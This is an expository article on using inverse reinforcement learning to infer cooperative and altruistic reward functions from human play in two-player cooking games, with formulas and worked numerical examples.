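# Inverse reinforcement learning from human play for cooperative and altruistic behaviour in games

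## Background on reward functions, human play and helping

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function that would explain someone's recorded behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and an agent acts to make the total as large as it can. The standard problem has a single decision-maker. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and a closely related method in economics, describes how IRL was used on 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. IRL can also be applied to recordings of people playing games together, to build an agent that works well with other players or helps them even when helping leaves it worse off.

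### The onion-soup game

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players control chefs who prepare and serve meals against the clock. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified it for research on how people and AI agents work together. Their kitchen is a grid of squares, and its only objects are onions, dishes and soups. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The chefs put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives all players a reward of 20. At every step a chef has six options: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square in front of the chef. For instance, a chef who interacts with a counter while holding an onion puts the onion down.

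When chefs share one score, a chef who helps a partner gains as much as the partner does. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, changed the rules so that the chefs' interests could differ, and recruited 300 people to play. In their version, each chef stays in one half of the kitchen, with its own stove and delivery area, and has a separate score that rises by 10 points per soup. A round lasts 60 seconds, and both scores and the clock stay on the screen. The left-hand chef has onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef has a long walk for each one. The halves share a single square, the "cooperation bridge", where the left-hand chef can leave an onion for the other to pick up. The right-hand chef can call for help, which makes an exclamation mark appear on the bridge. Leaving an onion there saves the right-hand chef the walk but takes time the left-hand chef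 could have spent making soup.

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning is easiest to see with the left-hand chef alone. The *state* is everything about the kitchen that bears on what can happen next: where the chef stands and faces, what the chef is carrying, how many onions are in the pot, how much time is left. An *action* is one of the six options. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A beginner with an onion in hand and the pot straight ahead might choose "interact" with probability 0.8 and fumble among the other five options the rest of the time. The reward is 10 on the step when a soup arrives and 0 on every other step, and the *return* adds these up over the round:

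G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, only the immediate reward matters at γ = 0, and all future rewards matter equally at γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, a soup due in 30 steps adds about 7.4 points to the current return. With γ = 0.9 it adds about 0.4, so a chef would choose one immediate point over the soup.

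Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. Rawat and Rust point out that chess suits it well because the reward is clear: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rule for how one state leads to the next, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

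### Adding the second chef

That description no longer holds once the other chef returns, because whether an onion on the bridge is still there five steps later depends on what the other chef does. In a *Markov game*, the next state depends on the present state and every player's action, so p(s′ | s, a) becomes p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). Each player also has a reward function, r₁ or r₂. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) rebuilt the soup game in software in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, where each step requires both players' actions and the code returns a separate reward for each player. A game in which r₁ and r₂ are always equal is called a common-payoff game. Examples include the kitchen of Carroll and colleagues and the tomato-soup kitchen in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), where a delivery rewards both players equally. The two-kitchen game, which keeps separate scores,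 is not a common-payoff game.

In a Markov game, a policy's return depends on the partner's policy, so no policy is good by itself. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the common-payoff game, an agent that trusts its partner to choose well goes left, expecting 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible outcome. In the competitive game, an agent that assumes its opponent will play perfectly expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. Overestimating the other player hurts the agent only in the common-payoff game, so an agent meant to work with people needs some account of how people actually behave.

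The partner also affects the data. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of game situations and the actions a player took in them, and in a Markov game every demonstration shows a player responding to a particular partner. A left-hand chef who never uses the bridge in a demonstration may not care about the other chef, or may have left two onions there earlier and seen that the other chef didn't take them.

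### Three ways to get a helpful agent

A designer could write a reward function by hand to make an agent in the left-hand kitchen help roughly as people do. Giving ten points for a soup is an obvious choice, but it is harder to put a number on helping. If the designer gives 5 points for each onion placed on the bridge, and the rules let a chef pick the onion up again, the agent can collect points without helping anyone by putting down and picking up the same onion until the clock runs out. Rewarding the agent for its partner's soups closes that loophole, but the designer must then decide how much a partner's soup is worth relative to the agent's own, and that number largely determines how generous the agent will be. The designer has then set by hand what the agent was supposed to learn from people. This is a long-standing problem outside games too. Driving a car, for example, involves many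 aims at once, and it is hard to write down exactly how to trade them off.

The second way is *behavioural cloning*, which trains an agent to copy demonstrated actions directly, without inferring a reward. Training adjusts a model, usually a neural network, to make each recorded action aₜ as probable as possible given the recorded state sₜ. It does this by minimising −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where π is the policy and the sum runs over the recordings. If people in a certain state passed the onion 20 times in 100, a well-fitted clone passes it with probability 0.2. The main advantage of the method is that it needs only recordings. Its weakness, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), is that training covers the demonstrated states but not the unseen ones that the policy's own errors produce. For example, a clone that turns one square too early may end up in a corner where no player ever stood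 holding an onion. Its next action there is a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from anything in the recordings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such errors as aggregating along the trajectory.

The third way is IRL, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as the converse of reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from behaviour. The designer then trains an agent on the inferred function by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the soup game, the inferred function might give a chef 10 points for their own soup and w points for each onion the other chef receives, where w is estimated from the recordings.

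The same work traces the problem to Russell in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it, the last for the realistic case where only a finite set of recorded trajectories is available. They wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to acquire a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also encountered the field's lasting difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero reward to everything fits all behaviour, because it makes no action better than another.

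Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took up the first of those uses. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation,

r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … ,

where each f measures something about the state, such as whether the other chef holds an onion, and each w is a weight for the algorithm to find. The designer therefore keeps a good deal of influence, because the list of features limits what any amount of data can reveal. If no feature refers to the other chef or to what reaches that chef, the inferred reward cannot express concern for them. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. For an agent that will stay in the kitchen where the experts played, that is enough.

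### Moving to a new kitchen

If a new kitchen layout moves the onion store and puts the bridge twice as far away, a clone that learned to go "two down and one left" from a particular square will walk into a counter. The inferred reward still applies because it depends on soups and onions, which the new kitchen also has, so the designer can use it to train a new policy without new recordings.

An example with invented numbers shows how the behaviour would adjust. Suppose a soup is worth 10 points to the agent and an onion in the other chef's hands is worth 5. Since a soup takes three onions, an onion in the agent's own pot is worth about 3.3 points, ignoring the time for cooking and serving. If the trip to the bridge takes as long as the trip to the pot, passing the onion earns more points, and the agent helps for as long as its partner takes the onions. In the new kitchen, one trip to the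 bridge takes as long as two trips to the pot, which together are worth 6.7 points, so the agent keeps its onions. Its concern for its partner is unchanged, but passing one onion now means giving up two in its own pot instead of one. A clone has learned only how often people passed onions in the old kitchen.

Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The tax had varied so little over time that researchers could not tell from past behaviour what a lower one would do. They instead estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then calculated what the same buyers would do under others.

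*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes IRL as assuming that the expert has a reward function which would produce the desired behaviour if an agent used it for planning in the new environment. IRL has to find that function, or one close enough to it, among all those that fit the recorded behaviour, and functions that fit equally well can lead to different behaviour in the new environment. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example. In the choice model they use, a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability with which people chose each action reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly. But this reward is only the copied policy in another form, so it transfers to a new kitchen no better than the copy does. An inferred reward transfers well when it captures what the players were trying to achieve, and a perfect fit to their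 play does not prove that it has captured this.

### Coordination, cooperation, altruism and reciprocity

*Coordination* means fitting one's actions to another player's so that they work together. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where one pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. The best plan is for the human to fetch the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the human is clearly going to get a plate. An agent that coordinates sees this and fetches the onion. An agent that expects the human to follow the best plan keeps heading for a plate, so both players try to do the same job. Because they share a score, the problem is a failure to coordinate rather than selfishness.

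*Cooperation* means contributing to a result that benefits both players. In one of the shared-score kitchens, neither chef can serve a soup alone, so one must pass ingredients across the counter and the other must cook and deliver the soup. Cooperation usually requires coordination, and players who are willing to cooperate can still coordinate badly.

*Altruistic behaviour* benefits another player but leaves the one who acts worse off. In the two-kitchen game, the left-hand chef who answers a call by putting an onion on the bridge gives up about a third of a soup and saves the other chef a long walk. In a kitchen with a shared score, handing an onion across a counter can look exactly the same on a recording, but it is cooperation because the giver shares the points. A researcher studying altruism therefore has to know the scoring rule and what each player stood to gain or lose under it.

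*Reciprocity* is helping in response to help received. A chef reciprocates if they collect onions the other player left on the bridge in one round and then, after moving to the better kitchen, leave some on the bridge in return. The return gift may still be altruistic if the chef loses points by it and never regains them. If the chef gives in order to receive again later, they lose points with each gift but may gain points over the whole exchange. Whether the giving is altruistic then depends on whether one counts points over a single act or the whole match.

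None of these definitions refers to what a player feels or intends. A left-hand chef may pass an onion out of concern for the other player, from a sense that the kitchens are unfair, because the exclamation mark is irritating, or in the mistaken belief that the scores are pooled. Oliveira and colleagues, who define altruistic behaviour by benefit and cost, measured what their players did but did not examine their beliefs or intentions. A reward function inferred from movements in a kitchen also does not show why the player helped, because the same positive weight on "the other chef has an onion" could describe a chef acting for any of these reasons.

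## Choosing a game and a form of reward in which helping can show

Researchers who want to infer concern for others from recorded play must choose the game and the form of the reward function before recording begins. The game must give selfish and generous players reasons to act differently, and the reward function must have a term that can represent that difference.

### Why a shared score hides altruism

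Suppose a player acts to maximise

R₁ = r₁ + λr₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the intrinsic rewards of the player and the partner, the parts that concern only each one's own goals. The altruism weight λ is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who counts the partner's reward as fully as their own. A player with a negative λ wants the partner to do badly.

When two chefs share a score and care only about points, r₁ and r₂ are the same number r, and the formula becomes R₁ = (1 + λ)r. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy earns the most, so every chef with λ above −1 has the same best policy. If a selfish chef and a devoted one both play their best, they both pass the onion whenever passing raises the joint score, and we can't tell them apart from any number of recordings.

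*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets up a common-payoff game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. This is sensible for specifying a robot that serves someone, but it makes it hard to tell how much people care about each other, because a player who helps the other also gains.

### What an onion costs

In an example with invented timings, two chefs have separate scores. The first earns 10 points every 12 seconds, so they lose 2.5 points by spending 3 seconds handing over an onion. The second earns 10 points every 20 seconds, so they gain 5 points from the 10 seconds they save by receiving it. If λ is the weight that the first chef's reward gives to the second chef's score, passing the onion changes that reward by −2.5 + 5λ, which is positive only if λ is greater than 0.5.

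The break-even weight is the points the helper loses divided by the points the partner gains. A single choice shows only whether a chef's weight is above or below it, so the researcher has to vary the helper's loss to narrow the range. If a longer walk to the bridge raises the handover time to 6 seconds, the helper loses 5 points and the break-even weight rises to 1. A chef who helps in the first kitchen but not in the second has a weight between 0.5 and 1.

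The calculation also assumes that the partner uses the onion. If the partner picks it up only half the time, the expected gain falls to 2.5 points and the threshold again rises to 1. A chef with λ = 0.8 would then stop helping, and a researcher who thought the partner always took the onion would infer that the chef's λ was below 0.5.

*Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) introduced the Zurich Prosocial Game, in which two characters follow separate paths to separate treasures. Gates fall across the paths, and a player can use a key to open the other character's gate. Participants helped significantly more often when they gave up little by doing so. *Inspired to Lend a Hand* describes a variant in which players gave up almost nothing by helping, because they had a key they no longer needed and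 about 50 seconds for a round that took 30 to 40. Anyone who puts even slight positive weight on the other player's reward should help, so the variant can identify people who refuse even a trivial favour but cannot distinguish mildly considerate players from very generous ones.

Players can show hostility only if the game gives them a way to harm each other. In the two-kitchen soup game, a chef can give or withhold an onion but has no easy way to lower the other chef's score. An indifferent chef (λ = 0) and a hostile one (λ = −0.5) both keep every onion, so their recordings look the same. A game that also let players lower each other's scores by giving up a little of their own would tell them apart.

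### Unequal kitchens and calls for help

If both kitchens were equally good, an onion would save the partner about as much time as the giver lost, and only a chef with λ above 1 would pass it. Putting one chef at a disadvantage lowers this threshold to a level that more players are likely to reach, but it also introduces fairness as a possible motive. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their game has an element of fairness, which the inferred reward functions may have captured along with altruism. One way to separate the two motives is to give the worse-placed chef a head start in points. The helper is then behind, but passing an onion still takes the giver as long and saves the partner as much time as before.

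A call for help makes it more likely that the helper knew help was wanted. Without one, a chef who keeps an onion may have been watching their own stove and not noticed that their partner needed it. Oliveira and colleagues programmed the partner to call every time it passed the bridge empty-handed, so every player received requests by the same rule. But signs of need can change how much people help. In Leiberg and colleagues' first experiment, players helped more when the other character showed distress. In the second, distress made no significant difference overall, though it raised helping when there was no earlier favour to return. A weight inferred from a game with frequent calls may therefore be too high for a game without them.

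### Repeated rounds and scripted partners

Playing several rounds gives more data on each player, but it also lets players repay each other. In Leiberg and colleagues' first experiment, having received help affected helping as much as cost did. Partial η², a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.52 for both and 0.10 for distress. A higher cost also reduced helping less when the partner had helped before.

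Players may also help because they hope to be repaid later. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* describes a version of the Zurich game with six trials in which the partner might be able to return the favour later and six in which the partner obviously could not. In both, the helper risked losing an item they might need. How much more often a player helped in the first set than in the second measures strategic helping, while help given to partners who cannot repay it is better evidence of altruism. Another solution is to change partners, as in *Back to the future*, where players saw a different supposed partner in each round. Oliveira and colleagues kept the same three-round format for everyone but inferred rewards from the first round only, before any player had been in a position to receive help.

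The players' partner was a program that they took for a person, as in *Inspired to Lend a Hand*. A scripted partner gives all players similar opportunities to help, and the researcher knows how often it will take an onion. But no one really benefits from a player's help, so the recordings are evidence of altruism only if the players believe someone does. McDonald and Gonzalez simulated a wait of 5 to 25 seconds before pairing people with an AI agent, and afterwards asked them whether they thought their partner was human.

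The partner's skill matters too. In McDonald and Gonzalez's shared-score kitchen, 18 pairs of people improved steadily over 20 episodes, while 23 people playing with the trained agent showed no significant change. The researchers attribute this to the agent's ability to do most of the work alone. A partner that needs little help gives a player few chances to offer any. Two human players do need each other's help, but both are still learning, so an early failure to help may come from clumsiness.

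### Points and money

Losing 2.5 points matters to players only as much as they care about points. Oliveira and colleagues paid players a flat fee, so players lost no money by giving away an onion, and they suggest that this may have accentuated the difference between their two groups of players. *Back to the future* likewise awarded 50 points for a treasure and 20 for a star without converting them to cash.

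McDonald and Gonzalez paid $1.50 plus a bonus of $0.03 for each dish delivered. If players were scored separately under such a scheme, an onion, as a third of a soup, would be worth one cent. The bonus was capped at $1.50, which a player reaches at the fiftieth dish. After that, giving would cost no money, so such a cap can make players look more generous late in a session. The lottery ticket in *Inspired to Lend a Hand* raises the same problem. Players earned it by reaching the treasure in at least four of five rounds, so a player with seconds to spare risked nothing by helping.

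Leiberg and colleagues compared helping in their Zurich game with giving in the dictator game, in which a player divides a sum of money with someone who has none. People who helped more tended to give more money, with a correlation of 0.35 in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second. These correlations are low enough that a weight learned from one game may not hold for the other.

### Four forms of reward

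The simplest form is the weighted sum of features that Abbeel and Ng assumed. For the soup game it could begin:

R(s) = w₁ × (onions in my pot) + w₂ × (the other player has an onion) + …

Oliveira and colleagues described each state with 18 numbers, most of them about the chef's own position and direction. One records whether the other chef has an onion, and another whether an onion is on the bridge. A reward that weights these numbers is easy to read and requires no theory of what the partner wants. However, it depends on where the onion is, whether or not any good comes of it. If the helper receives reward at every step while the partner holds an onion, the helper receives more when the partner dawdles than when the partner puts the onion straight in the pot.

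The altruism weight avoids this by referring to the partner's own reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write it for n players as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other players' intrinsic rewards).

Dividing by n − 1 makes λ a weight on the average of the others' rewards, so its meaning depends on group size. In a group of five, a gain of 5 points to one partner raises the others' average by only 1.25, so giving up 2.5 points to provide it raises a player's total reward only if λ exceeds 2. If every player has λ = n − 1, all have the same total reward and the game is fully cooperative. If every player has λ = −1, the total rewards sum to zero and the game is purely competitive. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that players know each other's intrinsic rewards and that a player's λ is the same towards everyone.

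*Social value orientation*, an idea from psychology, describes a preference for how rewards should fall between oneself and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

The target is 0° for an individualist, 45° for a player who wants an equal split, and 90° for one who wants everything to go to others. The weight w sets how much a departure from the target lowers the player's reward. Unlike λ, the angle describes a preferred result, so the same player may give in one situation and hold back in another.

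McKee and colleagues tested this reward only on simulated agents. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Populations in which every agent had a 90° target collected 564 points on average, while mixed populations averaging 75° collected 1,939. In the other game, HarvestPatch, the all-90° populations had the highest total but scored only 0.29 for equality, where 1 means equal shares. Most agents held back, so a few collected nearly everything. The agents also behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets, because their own reward still counted, so reading the target directly from the split of rewards would underestimate it.

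*Inequity aversion* is a dislike of unequal results. For two players with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the formula of Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, is

U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The α term applies when the player is behind and the β term when the player is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. Giving away a dollar while well ahead costs the player one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so a player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between giving and keeping it. With α = 4, a player who is behind would give up a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

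Fehr and Schmidt's model compares final payoffs, but in a Markov game the rewards arrive at different times. If rewards were compared step by step, a chef who serves a soup would be 10 points ahead for one step and level again on the next. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead compare running totals that fade over time. At each step, a player's total is the previous total times a number below 1, plus any new reward. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards in the same way before computing their angles.

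### When the helper is behind

In the invented kitchen, a helper who passes an onion loses 2.5 points and the partner gains 5, so the gap between them shifts by 7.5. The table shows each form of reward applied to the final scores. The first row counts 5 points once when the partner receives an onion. Angles are in degrees.

| Reward of the helper | Ahead, 40 to 20 | Behind, 20 to 40 | Ahead, but too late for the partner to use the onion |
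|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points for "the other player has an onion" | passes | passes | passes |
| Altruism weight λ = 0.8 | passes | passes | keeps |
| Target angle 45°, w = 0.6 | passes | keeps | keeps |
| Target angle 90°, w = 0.6 | passes | passes | keeps |
| Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.5 | passes | keeps | keeps |

All five helpers pass the onion when they are ahead and passing it is useful. If a game always gives the helper the better kitchen, most of the data will come from that case and will fit each of the five rewards about equally well.

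Under inequity aversion, the altruism weight depends on who is ahead. While the helper is ahead, the reward reduces to (1 − β)x₁ + βx₂, which is an altruism weight of β/(1 − β). When the helper is behind, it becomes (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂, a weight of −α/(1 + α). The inequity-averse chef in the table acts as if λ were 1 when ahead and −0.5 when behind. A researcher who observed the chef only while it was ahead could fit a constant λ of 1 and build an agent that keeps giving onions to a partner who is already winning.

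How people play the ultimatum game is evidence that being behind matters to them. One player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Someone with a constant λ of zero or more would never reject a positive offer, since accepting leaves both players better off. Yet Fehr and Schmidt report that across many studies people frequently reject low offers. Most proposals are between 40% and 50% of the sum, and almost none are below 20%.

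Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts behaviour in the dictator game poorly. Because it is linear, a player with β above 0.5 should give exactly half and one with β below 0.5 should give nothing. In Leiberg and colleagues' first experiment, about 40% gave half and 10% gave nothing, so the formula doesn't explain what roughly half the participants did. Fehr and Schmidt recognise that some people's dislike of being ahead is not linear. A constant λ predicts even less well, because it implies that players give everything if λ is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

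The actions available in a game also affect which part of a player's reward is visible in their play. Hughes and colleagues' games include a beam that players can use to fine each other. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if players pick too many, simulated agents that disliked having less than others fined those who took too much. The group did better even when only one agent in five had this dislike. The soup game has no fines, so the same dislike would only stop a chef from helping.

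None of these formulas accounts for the partner's earlier behaviour, although people clearly help more after receiving help. Fehr and Schmidt deliberately left intentions out of their model to keep it simple enough for games with many players. A feature such as "the partner helped me last round" could add reciprocity, provided the recorded state includes that information.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

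A designer who uses the feature "the other player has an onion" assumes that having an onion means being helped. Another designer might measure help by the seconds the partner saves, and would then give no credit for an onion left beside a full pot. A low weight on the feature could mean that players care little about helping or that the designer has defined helping badly.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn what each value means separately from how much a person cares about it. A *grounding* gives each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, its own reward function, which measures how well an action serves that value. A *value system* combines these functions using one person's weights. In their example, a driver who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability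 compares a fast city route, scored −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, with a slower motorway, scored −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though efficiency matters more to them.

The method learns the grounding from comparisons, where someone judges how much better one recorded sequence serves a value than another. Demonstrations alone would reveal less, because seeing a person always choose the best of three actions does not show how the other two rank. IRL then infers from the person's behaviour how much weight they give each value. For the soup game, a researcher could ask people which of two clips shows more help, then infer from their play how much weight they give to helping. This takes more work than only recording play, and it assumes people broadly agree on what the value means.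 Such agreement is harder to get for fairness, which some people understand as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work.

When people agree on what values mean but prioritise them differently, one average set of weights may not describe any of them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use one grounding for a whole society and sort its members into groups, each with its own weights and policy.

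Both papers use simulated agents in single-agent tasks, so neither tests the approach on people playing together, but the first has a result that bears on the choice of game. In a simulated firefighting task, the method recovered the weights almost exactly, for instance 0.201 and 0.800 for true values of 0.2 and 0.8. It was less accurate in a road network where fuel use and travel time tend to rise together. There, true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on sustainability, comfort and efficiency came out as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, yet the learned policy chose the same routes apart from ties. When two values nearly always favour the same action, many combinations of weights explain the behaviour equally well. A kitchen game with a shared score is the extreme case, because a chef's own points and the partner's points never differ.

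## Fitting a reward function to recorded play

Given a game, a form of reward and a set of recordings, researchers have to find the reward weights that best explain what the players did. Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy whose average feature totals matched the experts'. If people put an average of 1.2 onions on the bridge per round, the policy should do the same. But many policies can meet that condition. People also make mistakes, so there may be no informative reward under which every recorded action was the best one available. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with both problems by giving every possible sequence of play a probability.

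### Maximum entropy IRL

Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a sequence of play ζ, and let f̃ be their average over the recordings. Ziebart and colleagues look for probabilities P(ζ) that reproduce this average:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

Many sets of probabilities do so. They choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which spreads probability as evenly as the condition allows and so adds no preference that the recorded totals don't require. To find it, attach a list of multipliers w to the condition on features and a multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

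−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all possible sequences. The multipliers have become reward weights, and w·f(ζ) is the total reward of the sequence. Two sequences with the same total are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a sequence about 2.7 times as probable. A blunder is unlikely under this model but never impossible.

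Fitting then means choosing the w that makes the recordings as probable as possible. The average log probability of a recording is

L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f(ζ) under the model, so

gradient of L = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

which is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones. If people use the bridge more often than the model predicts, the weight on using it goes up. When the game itself has no randomness, L has a single peak, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best fit.

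### Sixteen shares in a hundred

Suppose that in each of 100 recordings a chef with one onion either shares it or cooks it, and 16 chefs share. Each option has its own weight, which starts at zero, so the model gives each a probability of 50%. The gradient is 0.16 − 0.50 = −0.34 for sharing and 0.84 − 0.50 = +0.34 for cooking. A step of size 1 moves the weights to −0.34 and +0.34, and the predicted rate of sharing falls to 34%. The next gradient is smaller, about −0.18 for sharing and +0.18 for cooking, and the next step lowers the prediction to 26%. The steps shrink towards zero as the prediction approaches 16% and the weights approach −0.83 and +0.83.

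The answer can also be found directly. The odds of sharing under the model are exp(w_share − w_cook), so

w_share − w_cook = ln(0.16 / 0.84) ≈ −1.66.

Only this difference is meaningful, because adding the same number to both weights doesn't change any of the probabilities. With 100 independent recordings, its standard error is about 0.27, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −2.2 to −1.1.

A negative difference doesn't show that people dislike helping, since it includes the soup they give up. In the invented kitchen, passing an onion loses the helper 2.5 points and gains the partner 5. If one point counts as one unit of reward in the exponential, the 16% implies −2.5 + 5λ = −1.66, so the altruism weight λ is 0.17. But players may be less consistent than this assumes. A *precision* κ that multiplies the reward inside the exponential can account for this, with a lower κ describing more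 erratic choices. With κ = 0.5, the same 16% implies −2.5 + 5λ = −3.32, and λ becomes −0.16. The sign of the inferred altruism therefore depends on how error-prone the researcher assumes the players are.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate sequence. If there are two equally good ways to cook the onion and one way to share it, the model predicts sharing a third of the time when all three have the same reward. A sharing rate of 16% then gives a fitted difference of −0.97 instead of −1.66.

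### The fitting loop

A round of 60 steps with six actions per step has about 5 × 10⁴⁶ possible action sequences, far too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working through states instead. Their loop, for a round of fixed length, goes as follows:

1. Compute the reward r(s) of every state from the current weights.
2. Work backwards from the end of the round. Set Z(s) = 1 for every final state, then compute Z(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s)) Z(s′) for each action and add these up to get Z(s). This collects the weight of every way the round could continue.
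3. Divide to get the policy: π(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
4. Work forwards from the starting state, using π and the rules of the game to compute how probable each state is at each step. The sum over steps is the expected number of visits to each state.
5. Multiply the expected visits by the features, subtract the result from the recorded totals, adjust the weights by a fraction of the difference and return to the first step. Stop when the difference is close to zero.

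The second and fourth steps use p(s′ | s, a), so the researcher needs a complete model of how the game responds to each action. For a small grid kitchen, the program's rules provide this model. Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to a much larger problem, the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 22 features such as road type and turns. Their demonstrations came from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks.

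The outcome of a chef's action can depend on what a partner does, so it is harder to predict than the outcome of a driver's choice of road. When outcomes are random, the 2008 method uses an approximation that favours gambles. Suppose keeping an onion is worth 1 to a chef, while passing it is worth 2 if the partner takes it and 0 otherwise, with even odds. Both options are worth 1 on average. The approximation gives passing a weight of (e² + e⁰)/2 ≈ 4.2 and keeping a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7, so it predicts passing 61% of the time. If people actually pass half the time, fitting the model to their play gives a received onion a value of 1.49 instead of 2.

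Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the remedy. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness in the player's own choices, given what the player knows at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the game. The backward pass then averages over outcomes before taking the exponential:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

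In the onion example, both options have Q = 1, so the model predicts passing half the time. The two versions agree when the game has no randomness. Causal entropy is still used, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to games with very many players.

### Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network

A weighted sum of features cannot express that an onion on the bridge matters only while the partner's pot has room, unless the designer adds a feature for that combination. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a neural network compute the reward from the features, so that it can learn such combinations. The rest of the loop barely changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's parameters θ is

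Σ over states of (recorded visits − expected visits) × ∂r(s)/∂θ.

The first factor comes from the forward pass, as before, and the second from standard backpropagation. If people spend 3 steps per round in some situation and the model predicts 5, the training signal is −2. Training then lowers the reward the network assigns to that situation and to others with similar features. A network with a single linear layer is equivalent to the original method.

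Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators who acted at random 30% of the time. Their method did about as well as earlier ones on existing benchmarks and better on a new one in which the reward varied sharply with the features. The method requires the game's transition rules and has to solve the planning problem again at every update. A flexible network can also fit noise in the recordings, so the researchers penalized large parameters.

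### Treating the partner as part of the kitchen

Everything so far concerns one player. The simplest way to use it on a two-player game is to fold the partner into the rules:

p₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. To the first chef, a partner who collects onions half the time is then no different from a conveyor belt that works half the time. This is exactly right for a scripted partner whose program depends only on the current state.

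The method works less well for two people. Each adjusts to the other, so the partner's policy π₂ may change between the first round and the third, and an average over both may match neither. The method also infers a reward for only one player, so the researcher has no reward from which to predict what the partner will do in a new kitchen.

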